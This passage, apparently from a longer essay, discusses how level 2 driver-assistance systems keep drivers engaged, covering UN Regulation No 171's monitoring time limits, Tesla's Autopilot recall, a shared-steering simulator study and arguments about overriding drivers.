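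The Act therefore also requires the vehicle to deal safely with a user who does not respond. A car approaching roadworks with its user asleep might slow down and pull onto the hard shoulder. On a road without one, it may have to stop in a traffic lane, where another vehicle could hit it.

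## Designing vehicles that respond to the driver's wider aims

The Tesla in the 2016 Florida crash might have protected its driver, even without recognising the lorry, if it had detected that he was not going to intervene and stopped safely, as Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest. Many countries now require level 2 cars to respond in roughly this way, with a time limit for each step.

### From a glance away to a safe stop

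The limits come from *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024), which covers level 2 systems under the name "driver control assistance systems". The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts the forum that writes vehicle rules for the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and many other countries. The United States is not a party to the underlying agreement.

The regulation requires cars to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes. Drivers count as visually disengaged when their gaze or head points away from everything relevant to driving at that moment. The maker decides which areas are relevant, but may not include the dashboard. To count as engaged again, the driver must look back for at least a fifth of a second, or longer if the situation requires it.

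Suppose a driver at 120 km/h drops a phone and starts looking for it in the footwell. The 2024 text sets these limits:

| Latest time after the driver looks away | What the car must do | Distance travelled by then |
|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Ask the driver to look at the road | 167 m |
| 8 s | Repeat the request more intensely, with a sound or vibration | 267 m |
| 13 s | Tell the driver to take over at least the steering immediately | 433 m |
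| 18 s | Begin a safe stop | 600 m |

A manufacturer may warn the driver sooner or skip a stage. If the car then brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, it takes another 17 seconds and 278 metres to stop. By then it has travelled almost 900 metres since the driver looked away.

The regulation partly addresses an earlier objection by the NTSB's Christopher Hart to systems that stop in a travel lane. If a car can change lanes without driver input or after the driver confirms, it must also be able to change lanes during an emergency stop on a highway, moving towards a slower lane or the emergency lane where this is safe.

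The car must prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds off it, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. In 2016, Autopilot let nearly six minutes pass between alerts.

If a driver's inattention triggers more than one emergency stop on a trip, the system must stay off until the vehicle is next started. This minimum requirement does not count failures across trips, so George McGee, the driver in the Benavides case, could still have kept getting strikeouts for months.

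### What the time limits cannot fix

When a driver falls asleep or becomes absorbed in a phone, the limits shorten the control gap from minutes to seconds. Nobody knows where the Florida driver was looking, but if he had been looking away for 20 seconds when the lorry turned, a car that met these limits would already have been slowing down.

Shorter lapses are harder to catch. In Tempe, the Uber operator's last look down lasted from about six seconds to about one second before impact, so a request at the five-second limit would have reached her just as she looked up. The regulation's provision on repeated short glances would have been more useful, since she kept looking down. It requires manufacturers to have a strategy for such glances, such as warning at once or requiring a longer look at the road before the driver counts as engaged again. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, long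 enough for the whole sequence to run.

The hardest case is a silent failure with a driver who seems attentive. Her eyes are on the motorway and her hands are on the wheel, but she is thinking about dinner. The car does not detect a broken-down lorry ahead, so it gives no hazard warning, and the camera does not detect her inattention, so she gets no attention warning either. UNECE acknowledges that monitoring is "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". The regulation defines driver disengagement as the system's own determination that the driver is unable to drive safely, so a daydreaming driver counts as engaged until the system determines otherwise.

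The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety organisation, makes the same criticism in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). A driver who is looking towards the road may not be mentally ready to act, and current eye-tracking cannot detect whether they are. Makers must also have some way to check on drivers who give no input for a long time, such as detecting drowsiness, but drowsiness detection could miss a driver who is wide awake and planning dinner.

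Other provisions reduce this danger by setting requirements for the car. It must have automatic emergency braking, and the assistance system may not switch that off, as Uber did with the Volvo's. The system must also aim to detect when it has left the conditions it was built for. The maker must document any limit the system cannot detect and convince the approval authority that the car is safe regardless. A gap remains when the assistance system and the emergency braking both miss a hazard and the driver looks at the road without noticing it. Research on vigilance suggests that this lapse in attention is fairly common on long trips, but how often all three fail together is unknown.

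Later amendments let level 2 systems do more. The first series allowed cars to start manoeuvres by themselves and let makers omit requests to hold the wheel, according to *UN R171* (2024) on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs. A UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). According to ETSC, the new rules let a car overtake without the driver's confirmation, with the driver's hands off the wheel on motorways and on it elsewhere, including in cities.

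The second series also strengthens driver monitoring. But when drivers may take their hands off the wheel, the car loses one of its two signs that they are supervising and must rely more on monitoring their eyes. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reports that Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but worried that the extensions might bring assistance too close to automated driving. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force did not answer the question, but said that each series added new uses and was not meant to correct safety deficiencies.

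That evidence matters because UNECE expects better systems to make drivers less watchful, as Suryana and colleagues found in their interviews. The task force now plans to pause while it waits for proposals and for feedback on how the regulation works in practice, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026).

### Tesla's recall of Autopilot

Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 after NHTSA, the American regulator, concluded that Autopilot did too little to keep drivers engaged. The recall's software update made visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from controlled-access highways or approached traffic lights and stop signs. It also temporarily suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

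When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it reported at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. It found that Autopilot combined weak checks on drivers with few restrictions on where and how they could use it, so drivers expected more of the system than it could do. This judgement was harsher than NHTSA's finding of no defect after the Florida crash.

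At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Some cars had crashed after receiving the update, and owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, which drivers could then easily reverse. A few crashes do not show that the update failed, because no software will prevent every crash. A fair test would compare crash rates before and after the update. The optional settings are a clearer weakness, because drivers who find the warnings annoying are the most likely to turn them down and may also need them most.

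In October 2025 NHTSA opened a separate investigation into Full Self-Driving after reports of cars running red lights and entering the wrong lane, partly to examine whether drivers had enough warning to intervene. More frequent attention checks would not ensure enough warning, since even a driver who is watching closely may learn of the car's mistake only as it enters the junction.

### Keeping the driver's hands in the work

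A car can leave drivers some of the steering instead of calling them back after their attention has drifted. George and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in a simulator. Under *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turn the wheel together, and the driver feels the automation's force through it. Under *traded control*, they take turns. The automation steers until the driver applies more than a slight force, then yields completely, and gradually resumes once the driver has eased off for a second.

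The 24 participants were students and researchers in Delft, aged 23 to 36. Wearing virtual reality headsets, they overtook slower traffic on a country road with oncoming cars. The car held its speed at 50 km/h, and they could only steer. Each drove once by hand and eight times with automation, four times in each mode, in random order. On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had not intervened.

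Participants reacted faster under shared control than under traded control, by an average of 1.33 standard deviations, which is a large difference. Some of it may come from the measurement, because the researchers timed reactions differently in the two modes. Under shared control, they timed the moment when the driver's force began to oppose the car's, and under traded control, the shift in authority. But drivers also kept a longer minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist under shared control. The researchers measured this the same way in both modes, and the difference was smaller, at 0.35 standard deviations.

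Sharing the wheel would plausibly help, because a driver who already has her hands on it can feel the car begin to turn the wrong way, perhaps before she sees where it is going. She also keeps more operational control, so she is still pursuing her aim partly by driving.

After each drive, participants rated from 1 to 10 whether they had enough control. Those who reacted more slowly tended to feel more in control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. If reaction time and the feeling of control were unrelated, chance would produce a link at least this strong about 1.4% of the time.

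One explanation is that people who feel in control become complacent and react late. George and colleagues doubt this because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. But their analysis separated the two modes, so complacency could still explain the differences between drives within each mode. They suggest that late reactions may require bigger corrections, which feel more like real control than small, early ones. Drivers gave the ratings after the drive, so a large, late correction may have raised them. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

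A driver's feeling that she is in control, or that the car is cooperating with her, is poor evidence that it is true. Study participants were more likely to think that the car understood them when it pushed less against their steering, even though it was following a fixed path and did not adapt to them. A manufacturer that tuned its cars by customer ratings might therefore produce one that feels easy to control but still leaves a control gap.

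The study is less informative about long-term use. The researchers warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, the automation failed on every automated drive, and each person spent only about 14 minutes on the main trials. Shared steering seems to help drivers who expect trouble, but it remains to be seen whether it keeps them alert after a hundred trips without trouble. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary.

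### Four properties to check and several ways to reduce risk

George and colleagues based their questions on four properties that Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues had proposed. The properties translate tracking and tracing into things that designers can examine:

1. The makers have clearly defined a *moral operational design domain*, which covers moral as well as technical limits on the system's use, and have built in mechanisms that keep the system inside it.
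2. The people and the automation have compatible representations of each other, their surroundings and that domain.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control what the system does.
4. Someone who is aware of their moral responsibility can be linked to each of the system's actions.

Autopilot lacked the first property in 2016 because its software did not enforce the limits in its manual. A moral domain could also exclude places where the car performs well technically. For example, a maker might disable a system on streets beside schools because a rare failure there would hurt children, who gain nothing from the driver's convenience.

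The second property would help with the broken-down lorry. If the car displays the vehicles it has detected, the driver can notice that the lorry is missing from the display. However, Regulation No. 171 treats looking at the dashboard as looking away. Projecting the display onto the windscreen might avoid this problem.

A level 2 car usually gives the driver more authority than ability to use it. The Florida driver had authority over the brakes until the end, but he needed a design that kept him able to use it. The fourth property matters more for responsibility gaps than for control gaps, because an engineer's knowledge that she will have to answer for a car does not by itself make the car safer.

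The four properties do not specify how much ability is enough or how strict the domain must be. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp at least offer the standard that the vehicle must not pose an unacceptable risk. They describe a control gap as a mismatch between a machine's power and the guidance of that power, so a maker can address the gap by changing either one.

The maker of the car that failed to detect the lorry could improve the guidance by training the system to recognise stationary vehicles from every angle. The maker could also improve the driver's contribution through monitoring or shared steering.

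Restricting what the system can do may be simpler. A driver who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 146 metres to stop from 120 km/h, but only about 80 metres from 80 km/h. A system that slowed down whenever its camera could not see the driver's eyes would give the driver and the system more time to respond, without needing to identify a specific hazard. It would also annoy drivers and, on a busy motorway, might create a new danger by driving much more slowly than the surrounding traffic. Keeping the system off unsuitable roads avoids that problem. If none of these measures makes the risk acceptable, the remaining option is not to sell the system.

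### When the driver's intentions conflict

Stopping the car for an unconscious driver does not override her, because she has formed no intention to continue at that moment. The conflict is sharper when a driver is actively steering or pressing a pedal. The question then is whether the car should refuse to do what she wants now in order to serve her plan to arrive safely.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's sample rule gives priority to the more distal reason, whereas Regulation No. 171 gives priority to the driver's input. Drivers can override the assistance by braking or accelerating harder than the system does, or by turning the wheel, which must require no more than 50 newtons of force, about enough to hold up a five-kilogram bag.

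The best argument for the sample rule is that people often act on incomplete information. Lucy, whose car swerved around a wreck in the fog, wanted to drive straight on only because she had not seen it, and she would surely be grateful afterwards. But the car can also be wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car detects an obstacle that is not there once every 10,000 kilometres, and a real one that its driver has missed once every 100,000. The driver would then be right in ten out of eleven disagreements. An unnecessary stop is usually much less harmful than a crash, so overriding the driver might still be worthwhile, but not if a lorry is close behind. If the maker reduced false detections to one every million kilometres, the car would be right in ten out of eleven disagreements, and the case for overriding the driver would be far stronger.

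Legal responsibility is another reason to let the driver prevail. As long as the law holds her responsible for the driving, it seems unfair to take away her authority over the car at the critical moment. A maker whose car overrules its driver should at least take responsibility for that decision. This argument doesn't rule out overriding the driver, but it makes overriding a poor fit for a system that its maker describes as mere assistance.

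McGee's crash suggests a compromise in which the car would monitor the driver's eyes, give the accelerator less weight while he is looking away, and respond to it normally once he has seen the road. A driver who presses the accelerator while looking for his phone has not considered the parked vehicle ahead, so the press is weak evidence that he wants to drive towards it. The regulation's rule on accelerating applies whether or not the driver is looking at the road.

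Neither argument for overriding the driver applies well to John, whose car made him stop at the wreck although he knew about it and wanted to go home. Stopping him may be defensible on other grounds, but it did not serve his wider aim. The same may be true of limits on speeding, since a driver may know the risk and accept it for herself, though not for a cyclist.

### The case for avoiding level 2

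All these measures try to improve partial automation, which some people think should not exist, or at least should not expand. ETSC argues that people are "notoriously ill-suited" to supervising a capable machine, and that letting cars do more while drivers remain fully responsible blurs the line between assistance and automation. It opposes the extension of level 2 rather than every level 2 system, but its reasoning could apply to them all. If people cannot supervise reliably, carmakers could let them steer, with emergency braking as a backup, or build cars that need no supervision.

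The second alternative fits Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's theory well. They point out that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control, and that better automation can increase such control by responding more reliably to people's plans. This alternative has also become easier for makers to pursue. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which requires makers to present a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

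A defender of level 2 can reply that driverless features will work only in some places for years, and that the realistic alternative elsewhere is manual driving. Manual drivers also get tired and look at their phones, and some Tesla users said that automation left them fresher and more aware of the traffic. This is a serious reply, but it depends on how level 2 compares with manual driving, and nobody has made that comparison properly. Europe is badly placed to make it because, as ETSC complains, the EU has no central agency to monitor crashes involving these systems, whereas American makers must report them to NHTSA.

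Level 3 automation prevents the user's inattention from leaving a control gap only if the car reliably detects when it needs help and keeps driving until the user is ready. Calling a car level 3 when it doesn't do this makes the problem worse, because the user has permission to look away.

Shared steering is a less drastic alternative that keeps level 2 automation. It gives up some of the comfort that people buy level 2 for, so a maker that adopted it might lose customers to a rival whose cars let the driver do less. A rule that applied to all makers could remove that disadvantage, but the amendments to Regulation No. 171 instead allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel.

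The case against level 2 is weakest for a system that only keeps its lane and distance on a motorway, with the driver's hands on the wheel and emergency braking in reserve, and much stronger for a car that starts turns and overtaking by itself in a city. UNECE accepts that such a car may not always comply with traffic rules, because the rules are complex and differ between countries, and states that the driver's involvement "is deemed to compensate for this". Under its 2024 text, the car should give at least three seconds' notice of a manoeuvre it starts itself, where possible. At 50 km/h the car travels about 42 metres in that time, while the driver has to notice the message, check for cyclists and oncoming traffic, remember who has priority and decide whether to stop the car. An alert driver might manage this at one junction, but in a city she would have to do it at every turn.
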